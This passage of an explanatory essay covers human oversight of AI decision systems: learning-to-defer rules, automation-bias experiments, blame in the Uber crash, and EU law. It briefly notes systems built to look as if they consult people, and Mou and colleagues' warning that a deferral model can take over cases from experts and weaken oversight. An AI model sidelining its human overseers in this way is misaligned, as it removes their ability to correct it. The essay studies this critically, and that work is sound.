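Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, partly for a mathematical reason. With the same oracle, a program that can keep asking and calculating can solve more problems than one that must stop at the oracle's answer. Suppose an oracle can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, and somebody wants to know whether a program will run forever. A machine that can process the answer only has to reverse it. Under endpoint action, the machine must output the answer unchanged, and mathematicians have proved that no general method of rewording the question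 will then work. Chiodo and colleagues leave open when this difference matters for human oracles. It may rarely matter, because a developer can usually ask a person the opposite question.

Their practical reasons are easier to apply. Each real query gives the person more influence over the result, another chance to bring in their own values, and a chance to catch a mistake before the program acts on it. The program also has to put its intermediate steps into a form a person can understand, so less of the process is hidden. A driver who hears "when do you need to be there by?" learns that the arrival time affects the plan.

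Chiodo and colleagues base these arguments on the structure of the systems and have not tested them in trials. They also say that long exchanges can go wrong when people get tired, when their biases add up over many small choices, or when the large number of questions hides the fact that none of them matters much.

The drawback they stress most is that the program becomes less predictable, because every real query adds a branch. Ten yes-or-no questions create up to 1,024 paths through the program, and if the number of questions has no fixed limit, nobody can list the paths beforehand. A record of the exchange makes it easier to follow what happened, but if the set-up fails, tracing the failure to one person's answer is harder.

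A system can appear to involve people more than it does. A planner might ask every driver the same short list of questions, such as whether they prefer speed or efficiency and how far apart fuel stations may be. Chiodo and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to one large question, because the whole list could go on a single form. Developers can also add questions that the machine could answer itself ("What is 1+1?"), or ask for a judgement and then ignore it. An inspector can easily confirm that a person is present, but confirming that the program always asks a real question requires knowing what it does with every possible answer.

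One gap in the account is that it measures influence rather than decision authority. It can therefore rate someone watching recommended videos as more involved than a physician prescribing treatment, although only the physician decides. If an evening of videos counts as one long computation, the viewer's repeated likes and skips amount to many real queries, so the recommender is an involved interaction. A physician who reads a warning about diabetes and then settles the prescription may take only one step that counts, at the end.

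The account's other gap is that it cannot describe a person who does nothing, because an oracle always answers at once. A planner that waits for the driver to accept its route and a car that sets off unless the driver objects would both count as trivial monitoring. Baum and Laux would distinguish them, calling the driver a gate in the planner and a switch in the car.

### When a model hands over a case

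Chiodo and colleagues define what it means to consult a person, but give no rule for when a program should do so. Deferral is such a rule. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, cite an existing use in content moderation on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm removes material that is easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest.

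The basic rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that could decline to recognise a character. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the form that takes the expert into account: hand over a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, the model should hand over a case when

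$$1 - p \;\ge\; e + c$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, *e* is the person's error rate and *c* is the cost of asking, measured in mistakes. Suppose the person is wrong in 10% of cases and asking costs 0.05, so that twenty requests cost as much as one mistake. The right-hand side is 0.15. The model should therefore hand over every case in which its confidence is below 0.85. (At exactly 0.85 the two choices cost the same.)

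Of the three messages, the spam filter passes only the newsletter to an employee. It gives the newsletter a 0.52 probability of being spam, so it would have a 0.48 chance of being wrong if it decided alone, while asking an employee has an expected loss of only 0.15 from mistakes and effort. The filter gives the lottery notice a 0.97 probability of being spam and the fake invoice a 0.97 probability of being genuine, so it classifies both itself and lets the invoice through.

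A more skilled employee would not have helped. Asking carries a penalty of 0.05, so even an employee who never made mistakes would see only cases where the filter's confidence was below 0.95. The filter's estimated chance of error on the invoice was 0.03, so the invoice would still not have reached the employee.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule needs calibrated confidence, which means that the model is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.90. If it is right in only 70% of them, it keeps cases with an expected error of 0.30 when handing them over would have meant an expected loss of 0.15. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies one model passing cases to another, notes that the ideal rule depends on the true probabilities, which developers can only estimate. The harm from a wrong choice grows with the difference between the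 two models' chances of error, so poor estimates do little harm where the models are about equally good. But calibration describes groups of cases, so even a perfectly calibrated filter will be wrong about 3 in every 100 messages where its confidence is 0.97, and the invoice may be one of them.

The simple rule also requires knowing the person's error rate, and it applies the same rate to every case. Suppose the employee is wrong 10% of the time overall but 45% of the time on newsletters. Asking about the newsletter then has an expected loss of 0.50, slightly more than the 0.48 for leaving it to the filter.

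Learned deferral replaces the fixed rate with an estimate for each case. Mozannar and Sontag train a model on examples for which they have both the correct label and the expert's answer. Alongside the ordinary labels, the model has one more output, "defer". It assigns each output a share *q*, and the shares add up to 1. For a case *x* with correct label *y* and expert's answer *m*, training minimises

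$$L = -\log q_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The first part rewards a high share for the correct label. The second part rewards a high share for deferring only when the expert was right, since the bracketed term is then 1 and otherwise 0. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model that minimises this loss perfectly defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best label. If the employee has a 0.90 chance of being right about the newsletter, the ideal shares are 0.27 for "spam", 0.25 for "not spam" and 0.47 for "defer", so the model defers. For the invoice they are 0.51 for "not spam", 0.02 for "spam" and 0.47 for "defer", so the model labels it itself. This version leaves out the cost of asking, which Mozannar and Sontag say is easy to add.

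Training the model and the deferral rule together can also change which cases the model learns to classify well. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of cases, a larger one that the expert classifies perfectly and a smaller one. The model can only separate the labels with a straight line. If it is trained alone, it has to fit one line to both groups and will probably fit neither. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, and the training examples will show where that information helps.

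### When the person's accuracy changes

Learned deferral still usually assumes that the person performs equally well all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the error rate on all scans rose by the same amount, from about 0.17 to 0.28, the cutoff in the rule above would fall from 0.78 to 0.67. The model would then keep many late-morning cases that it would have handed over in the early morning.

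Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts in this way. For each new case, a network with a memory of earlier cases receives the image and a note of whether the expert's last checked answer was right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who got worse during each working day and partly recovered after breaks. They measured AUROC, the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it. The average was 0.836, compared with 0.792 for ordinary deferral. They exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make differences between the methods visible, so a hospital should expect a smaller improvement.

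A test closer to real behaviour replayed the actual answers of three people who had sorted small photographs into ten categories and whose accuracy had changed over a session. The new method was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary deferral, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. In a simulated version of this test, withholding all feedback about the annotator's mistakes lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from learning how accuracy usually changes over a session. Feedback mattered more when the annotator departed from that pattern.

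Two other papers from 2026 let the penalty for asking a person vary. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), experts have limited capacity, so the penalty for one more request depends on how busy they already are. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for the person's accumulated workload when assigning each case, because a request now can make the person less accurate later. It mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends deferral to several people. Its experiments include a penalty of 0.05 for asking, as in the example above. The experts had different strengths, and the algorithm learned to send images to those better suited to them.

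The choice of which cases to defer can also affect the person's accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) points out that models tend to defer a disproportionate number of cases from rare categories, which are harder for them. A person may then see one kind of case repeatedly, which can trigger cognitive biases and worsen their judgement. If so, the person's error rate on an ordinary mix of cases is the wrong one to use in the deferral rule.

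Learning about the person is also difficult because the system usually gets data on whether they were right only from the cases it hands over. If it classifies a radiologist as tired at noon and stops handing her cases, it cannot detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

### Whoever sets the threshold decides who decides

Under deferral, the AI decides some cases itself and hands the others to a person, who has full authority over those cases only. Punzi, Setzu and colleagues, in *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, observe that the AI starts every handover and that the human expert is expected to "blindly accept all predictions" in the cases the AI keeps. The expert cannot ask to take over any of those cases. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, a case handed to the person is an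 endpoint action, and a case the AI keeps involves no query.

The asking cost therefore affects how decisions are divided between the filter and the employee. Suppose a calibrated filter receives 1,000 messages. Its confidence is 0.98 for 700 of them, 0.88 for 200 and 0.60 for 100, and the employee is still wrong 10% of the time. The filter would make 78 mistakes on average if it decided every message alone.

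| Cost of asking | Confidence below which a person decides | Messages a person decides | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 300 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 100 | 48 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 | 78 |

The filter and the employee are the same in every row. A manager who raises the cost from 0 to 0.05 for efficiency takes away two thirds of the employee's decisions and causes four more mistakes. Raising it to 0.35 takes away the rest, even though the system's documentation could still include a deferral rule.

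Such changes are becoming easier to make. Soen and colleagues study post-hoc deferral, in which the developer leaves a finished model unchanged and trains only the rule for handing over cases, because retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive. Their method maintained its performance at different rates of deferral without further training, so an organisation can adjust the rate as needed. Baum and Laux would class this as *anticipatory* control, in which a person sets limits before the system acts and revises them after observing its behaviour. That person judges whether the range of permitted decisions is acceptable and may never review individual cases.

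The formula also leaves open whose costs count. The company pays for the employee's time, but a customer may bear the loss from a fraudulent invoice. If the company sets *c* from its own wage bill alone and treats all mistakes alike, the rule will minimise a total that does not reflect the customer's loss.

In Mou and colleagues' system, the effective threshold changes automatically with the software's estimate of the expert. They warn that this can reduce human oversight, because the model takes over more cases when its estimate of the expert's reliability falls, and the model may be the one that is wrong. They want experts to remain able to override it. They also warn that an employer could use the record of an expert's mistakes to monitor that person.

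An alternative is to leave every decision with the person and let the software choose only what to show. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) takes this approach, and describes an earlier experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or miss their trial. The system showed an algorithm's risk score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's own first estimate. People made every final prediction, but the software controlled part of the information they had. Their predictions were better than when they always saw the score.

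The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager still approves every decision.

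### Four tests of who decides

A reader can learn most of how any system divides decision authority between person and machine by asking four questions, without seeing its code. The questions work best when asked about one decision at a time, such as which video plays next or which drug the patient gets.

| | Video recommender | Physician's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The software, for each new video | The physician, who sees the patient and proposes a drug |
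| Who sets the options? | The software, from what people have uploaded | The physician; the software adds a reason to reconsider |
| Who acts if the other is silent? | The software shows another video | The physician prescribes as planned |
| Who can change the goal? | The company that runs the service | The physician, together with the patient |

The question about starting covers both the order of events and who takes the initiative. Wilson and colleagues propose asking whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human contribution. In the clinic it comes after, so the physician has already formed a view when she reads the warning. A viewer opens the app, but from then on the software acts first each time.

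Authority is harder to judge when the machine supplies the options, because a person who chooses freely from a list may not know what is missing from it. Natarajan and colleagues describe another medical system, in which the AI generates candidate treatment plans and the physician selects and tailors one. They class this as collaboration with the physician in charge. She makes the final choice, but how much authority that gives her depends on whether she can add her own plan and whether she would think of one after reading the list.

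One way to tell how decision authority is divided is to ask what happens if the person or the machine does nothing. If the user doesn't respond, an AI agent that needs approval won't make a payment, but one that pays unless the user objects will. In a deferral system, the result can differ from case to case. The model acts on the cases it keeps and hands the others to a person, and somebody has to specify what happens to a handed-over case that nobody picks up.

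The people who set a system's goal often take no part in individual decisions. A physician may decide that relieving acute pain matters more than keeping blood sugar down, and the software cannot overrule her. But she may be unable to change what the software warns about if the hospital or the manufacturer controls that. A viewer can dislike a video, but if the company has set the recommender to aim for long viewing times, the viewer usually cannot change that.

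Some of the four answers may point to the person and others to the machine. Natarajan and colleagues list automated grading as a task for a system with the AI in charge. The software gives feedback on assignments, while the instructor sets the grading scheme and reviews uncertain cases. The software acts first on each assignment and carries on if the instructor says nothing, but the instructor determines what counts as good work. A student who wants to contest a grade should go to the instructor about the scheme, and should also ask who set the confidence level below which the instructor reviews an assignment.

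## Whether the person named as decision-maker really decides

An instructor who reviews uncertain grades and a physician who signs every prescription have formal authority, but they may still approve whatever the machine produces. Their actual influence depends on how often their judgement changes the result and whether those changes improve it.

Researchers can learn little from ordinary records about whether the named decision-maker really decides. A benefits officer who accepts 98% of a system's recommendations may be working with a very good system or may have stopped reading the files. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they know which pieces of advice are wrong. Someone who really decides should reject most of the wrong advice while still accepting the good advice.

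### Why people go along with a machine

In automation bias, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people either overlook problems that a system fails to flag or act on its incorrect advice. The physician treating the knee would make the first mistake if she stopped asking about diabetes because the software usually warns her. She would make the second if she withdrew a sound prescription because of a false warning. The report attributes these mistakes to people missing signs of an error, believing the system's judgement is better than their own, or preferring mental shortcuts.

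Always agreeing with a system can be sensible. If the system is right in 95% of cases and its user in 85%, and the user cannot tell which cases the system gets wrong, agreeing every time produces the fewest mistakes. But a user who always agrees catches none of the system's mistakes, so their approval does not work as a check.

People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Some people cannot check at all. A loan officer who receives only an applicant's credit score has no grounds for a different opinion.

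A heavy workload can make people trust a machine too little as well as too much. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried guns past the AI security scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where staff searched anyone the scanners flagged. Early reports suggested human error in the search. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the scanners may have raised so many false alarms that the staff grew tired and stopped believing them. If so, the staff showed the opposite of automation bias, and the company that chose the scanners' settings would have helped to cause their distrust.

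Disagreeing with the system can be risky for an employee, who will have to explain the decision if it turns out to be wrong, whereas an employee who agreed can blame the system. Loyalty to an employer can also discourage disagreement. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 recruitment and banking professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

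The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, and were right to do so in 29 cases and wrong in 38. The wrong changes made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but under pressure the pathologists' estimates seemed to be further from the truth.

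This 7% understates how persuasive the bad advice was, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Pathologists who were initially right and then received incorrect advice must have followed it more than 7% of the time.

### What happened when the advice was wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects physicians from automation bias. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. One group received sound recommendations for all six cases,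 while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three.

Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

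These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 23 points. The physicians were free to ignore the advice and use conventional resources instead.

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. Ten were in their first three years and ten were more advanced. Each read 15 invented reports of breast scans and recommended biopsy, more imaging, a follow-up or routine screening. Every report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate at least 33 percentage points higher or lower. Each resident was randomly assigned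 a set containing only one version of each case.

The early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimates were sensible and 45.3% when they were wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25 answers) to 48% (12 of 25). The advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that even experts were vulnerable. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

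| Readers | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents (Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents (Atman and colleagues) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did no better with wrong advice than the early-stage residents, though the tasks were different, since the residents read written findings and did not have to interpret an image. One possible reason is that about half of the estimates the residents saw were wrong, some of them obviously. The advanced residents noticed the errors and gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5. Dratsch's radiologists had just watched the system get ten cases right. Doctors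 may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong answer from a real product that is seldom wrong, although neither experiment tested this directly.

Neither the Pakistani trial nor the one with residents included a group without AI, so the gaps combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, separated these effects by recording people's judgements before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. Harm from bad advice therefore made up roughly a quarter of the total gap for the whole group and over two fifths for students.

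Knowing the task may protect people from wrong AI advice more than knowing about AI does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Its statistical model predicted that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow wrong AI advice on easy items. People's background in AI and their beliefs about it made no significant difference. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the result cannot show which part of their education or character helped.

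These error rates may not apply directly to hospitals and offices, because the participants had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used crowdworkers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when specialists did tasks that matched their own work. The survey covers only a few studies, but it suggests that some laboratory participants follow the AI because they have no incentive to check it.

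### When people overrule the system

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. A high rate of overruling therefore does not prove good oversight.

In the main experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, run in 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants twelve times. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done in an earlier test. Some chose alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

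The professionals followed the AI surprisingly little. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

But the AI still influenced whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias, since people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their results also show that a system can shift decisions overall in one direction even when the people in charge often disagree with it, so counting overrides would not have revealed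 the AI's influence.

Evidence closer to clinical work comes from breast screening, where many programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined readings in which AI gave the first opinion and a person the second. Second readers were better at overturning the AI's wrong opinions than a colleague's, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had detected. Final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold it flagged more healthy patients and the second readers' corrections did not fully make up for this.

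A Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, found that when consultants and the AI disagreed, the AI was right in 174 of 319 readings (55%). For junior residents it was right in 560 of 838 (67%). Most of these were cancers that the reader had missed. The figures count differences between readings, not deliberate decisions to overrule the AI. Still, a junior who rejected the AI's view in every disagreement would have been wrong twice as often as right, while a consultant who always accepted it would have been wrong in 45% of disagreements.

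Evidence from officials' everyday work is scarcer, but one large trial is encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised, in a sample of 4,681, whether child protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which reports to investigate. With the algorithm, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers directed more investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow the predictions mechanically. Grimon and Mills also estimated the results of letting the algorithm decide alone, and concluded that workers and algorithm together would be both more efficient and fairer.

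This is strong evidence that officials can use a helpful algorithm well, but weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful one, because the trial compared having the tool with not having it and included no planted errors.

### Oversight as cover, and the person who takes the blame

In 2022, Ben Green examined policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. He distinguished three kinds of rule: those that restrict fully automated decisions, those that stress the official's discretion, and those that require "meaningful" human input. According to Chiodo and colleagues, Green argued that such rules generally fail to fix the fundamental flaws of controversial algorithms, while making them look legitimate and shielding agencies and vendors from accountability. For example, an agency criticised for using a biased risk score can reply that an official always makes the final decision.

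Green argues that people cannot reliably do what the rules require of them. He also argues that, because the rules are written as if they could, agencies adopt algorithms that they could not otherwise defend. The experiment with recruiters and bankers supports the first claim, since the overseers knew that one AI discriminated and still failed to stop it. The child protection trial is evidence against any general claim that officials merely rubber-stamp algorithms' outputs, but it does not refute Green, because he criticises flawed algorithms and the one in the trial reduced harm. Testing his second claim requires evidence about how agencies choose and defend their systems, which experiments on individual decisions cannot supply.

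Green wanted agencies to carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, they would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review the case.

In a 2019 article, Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how an overseer absorbs the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and its maker. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the one nearest the accident, who may have had little control over it.

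The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 fits the description closely. A self-driving test car operated by Uber hit her as she crossed the road. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Chiodo and colleagues set out the timing from the official investigation:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The operator was looking down, allegedly at a phone |
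| 5.6 seconds | The software first detected the pedestrian |
| Next 4.1 seconds | It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", since its developers had not prepared it for people crossing outside a crossing |
| 1.5 seconds | It first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | It first warned the operator |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the wheel |

Nobody can respond usefully to a warning in a fifth of a second. The operator had also spent 19 minutes with nothing to do except keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. Investigators criticised the company's safety culture, but only the operator faced criminal liability.

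The operator bore some blame, since someone watching the road might have seen the pedestrian without any warning. Elish's idea can still apply to a person who is partly at fault, as long as the blame they carry belongs largely to others. Uber had chosen the software, the timing of the warnings and the design of the job, which demanded constant attention but gave the operator almost nothing to do.

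If designers count on the operator to catch mistakes while the operator counts on the software, each may take less care. Chiodo and colleagues compare this to social loafing, in which people put in less effort when they share a task. This set-up can be as harmful as having no person involved.

### Does oversight work when people have time, information and power?

The usual reply to Green and Elish is that they criticise only bad oversight. *Human-controllable AI* describes meaningful human control as the ability to change what the system does through informed choices made in adequate time. If a physician disputes a diagnosis, for example, the software must let her change it and must act on the change. Sterz and colleagues, whom Chiodo and colleagues cite, give four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their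 own judgement, have the power to intervene, and have intentions that match the purpose of the oversight.

Oversight fails without these conditions. When fire broke out in the attic of Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, the alarm system had no AI, but it left the response to people. An employee on his third day in the job received a fire message that did not give the exact location. French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so he sent a guard to look. The climb to the cathedral's attic took six minutes, but the guard went up into the wrong building, next door. The employee then tried to reach his manager instead of calling the fire brigade, and had to wait for a call back. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the firefighters. The employee lacked information and support, and apparently did not feel entitled to make the call himself.

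Supplying the conditions may not be enough. The power to reject advice is clearly necessary, but every participant in the experiments with wrong advice had it in full and they still did worse. The Pakistani physicians did not even have to look at the advice.

More time helped less than one might expect. The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The pathologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one about as often without time pressure as with it. Time may matter more where checking takes long or where there is almost no time, as in the Uber car.

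The evidence is strongest for information, if that includes the skill to use it. The early-stage and advanced residents read the same reports with the same authority, and only the early-stage group deferred. But having a clear explanation of each grade and knowing how each AI treated gender and nationality did not protect the recruiters and bankers. They said afterwards that they wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, neither of which they had. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Commission body behind the research, recommends both.

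The recruiters and bankers also did not meet the fourth condition. Some of them had discriminatory preferences, and in the interviews professionals put the company's interests first. More time and power would not have made such people better at preventing discrimination, and might even have led them to overrule the fair AI more often.

The reply is right that oversight can work, and the child protection trial is a good example. But this defends a particular system only if somebody has checked that the conditions for effective oversight are met there. An organisation could check by inserting known mistakes into the recommendations, with a safeguard to keep them from affecting anyone, and counting how many its staff catch. Without such a check, someone can excuse any failure of oversight by saying that the overseer must have lacked understanding or self-control.

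### How European law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but under some of them the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. If "solely" is read narrowly, a company could escape the rule by having an employee click "approve".

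The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap on December 7, 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked for information about their score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

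This moves the legal decision to whoever, or whatever, really settles the matter. Otherwise the borrower might get answers from neither company, because the lender might not know how the score was produced and the agency could say it had decided nothing. Chiodo and colleagues class the arrangement as trivial monitoring, one of their three set-ups, because the person at the lender who seemed to make the final choice considered only the score, which a program could have done just as well.

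The court did not define "strongly". Article 22 probably covers lenders whose staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, but the recruiters and bankers in the 2023 experiment would be a harder case. They rejected the AI's advice so often that it would be odd to call their decisions solely automated, yet the generic AI still led them to discriminate. Article 22 is aimed at decisions that a person has effectively handed over to a system, and does little about systems that only influence the person's decision. Other rules, including those against discrimination, have to cover that influence.

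Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

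These requirements are close to the conditions that defenders of oversight propose. The trial in Pakistan suggests that training may not be enough to meet one of them, since physicians still accepted mistakes after a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI. Chiodo and colleagues also object that a person who sees only a probability of default cannot tell whether it infringes an applicant's fundamental rights, so the law may require a superhuman overseer.

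Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement.
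- August 2, 2028, for AI in products already regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers the sections of the Act that contain these duties. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so developers still have no official standard defining effective oversight in practice. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the data protection law, which has applied since 2018.

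### Does deeper involvement make responsibility harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues think the law focuses too late in the process, on the moment when a person signs off. They want it to require at least a real final choice and ideally "involved interaction", in which a person and a program exchange many questions and answers. In a credit application, the program might prompt an officer to say whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, or what could make up for a missing credit history. The officer could then notice a bad criterion before it affected the result.

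They also argue that as the person gains influence, it becomes harder to work out who caused a failure, because each answer changes what the program does next and each question changes how the person sees the case. They call this trade-off unavoidable.

Their lending example shows the difficulty. Suppose the officer says that the postcode should count. The program looks up how many people in that area have defaulted, and refuses the loan. Because the program in their account follows fixed rules, an investigator with a complete log can run it again with the same answers and get the same refusal. The investigator can also change the officer's answer to "no". The program might then ask about the missing credit history. The officer never had to answer that question, so nobody can be certain whether the applicant would have got the loan.

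This problem is real and grows with the number of questions that depend on earlier answers. It supports the claim that long exchanges make it harder to isolate the effect of one person's answer, but it does not show that responsibility must become harder to assign in general.

One weak point is that Chiodo and colleagues treat predicting what a program will do as the same as explaining what it did. A developer predicting the result has to consider every path the program could take, while an investigator with a log has to explain only the one it took.

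Chiodo and colleagues also describe the trade-off inconsistently. In their summary, it is between explaining the AI and assigning responsibility. Later they argue that involving a person more deeply makes that person's role harder to explain, which makes responsibility harder to assign. In this second version, which fits their argument better, both become harder in exchange for giving the person more influence.

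A simple set-up also doesn't guarantee that the right person takes responsibility. The Uber operator had almost no part in the car's calculations, so it was easy to name a human who had failed. That made it easier to overlook the people who had designed the warning system. Chiodo and colleagues use the case to argue against scapegoating the nearest person.

Responsibility also depends on who had a duty to prevent the harm, and assigning it does not always require tracing the exact cause. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in asbestos. Some workers had been exposed by several employers, and doctors could not establish whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that each employer who had materially increased the risk was liable in proportion to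 the exposure it had caused. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible employers. Under either approach, a court could hold a company liable for a badly designed exchange between a person and a program without identifying which of the program's answers caused the harm.

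## How a system judges the people and sources it learns from

In the oversight experiments, people had to work out when a machine's advice was wrong. Developers of systems that learn from people have the reverse problem, because their software must estimate how reliable each person is. Suppose a company's spam filter retrains on its users' corrections. It receives the same kind of click from a user who marks a real invoice as spam by clicking the wrong button, from several users who share a prejudice and mark everything in a foreign language as spam, and from a fraudster who opens a few accounts and marks fake invoices as genuine.

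This is why Natarajan and colleagues want such a system to model people's credibility. Active learning usually skips this step and assumes that the oracle is correct.

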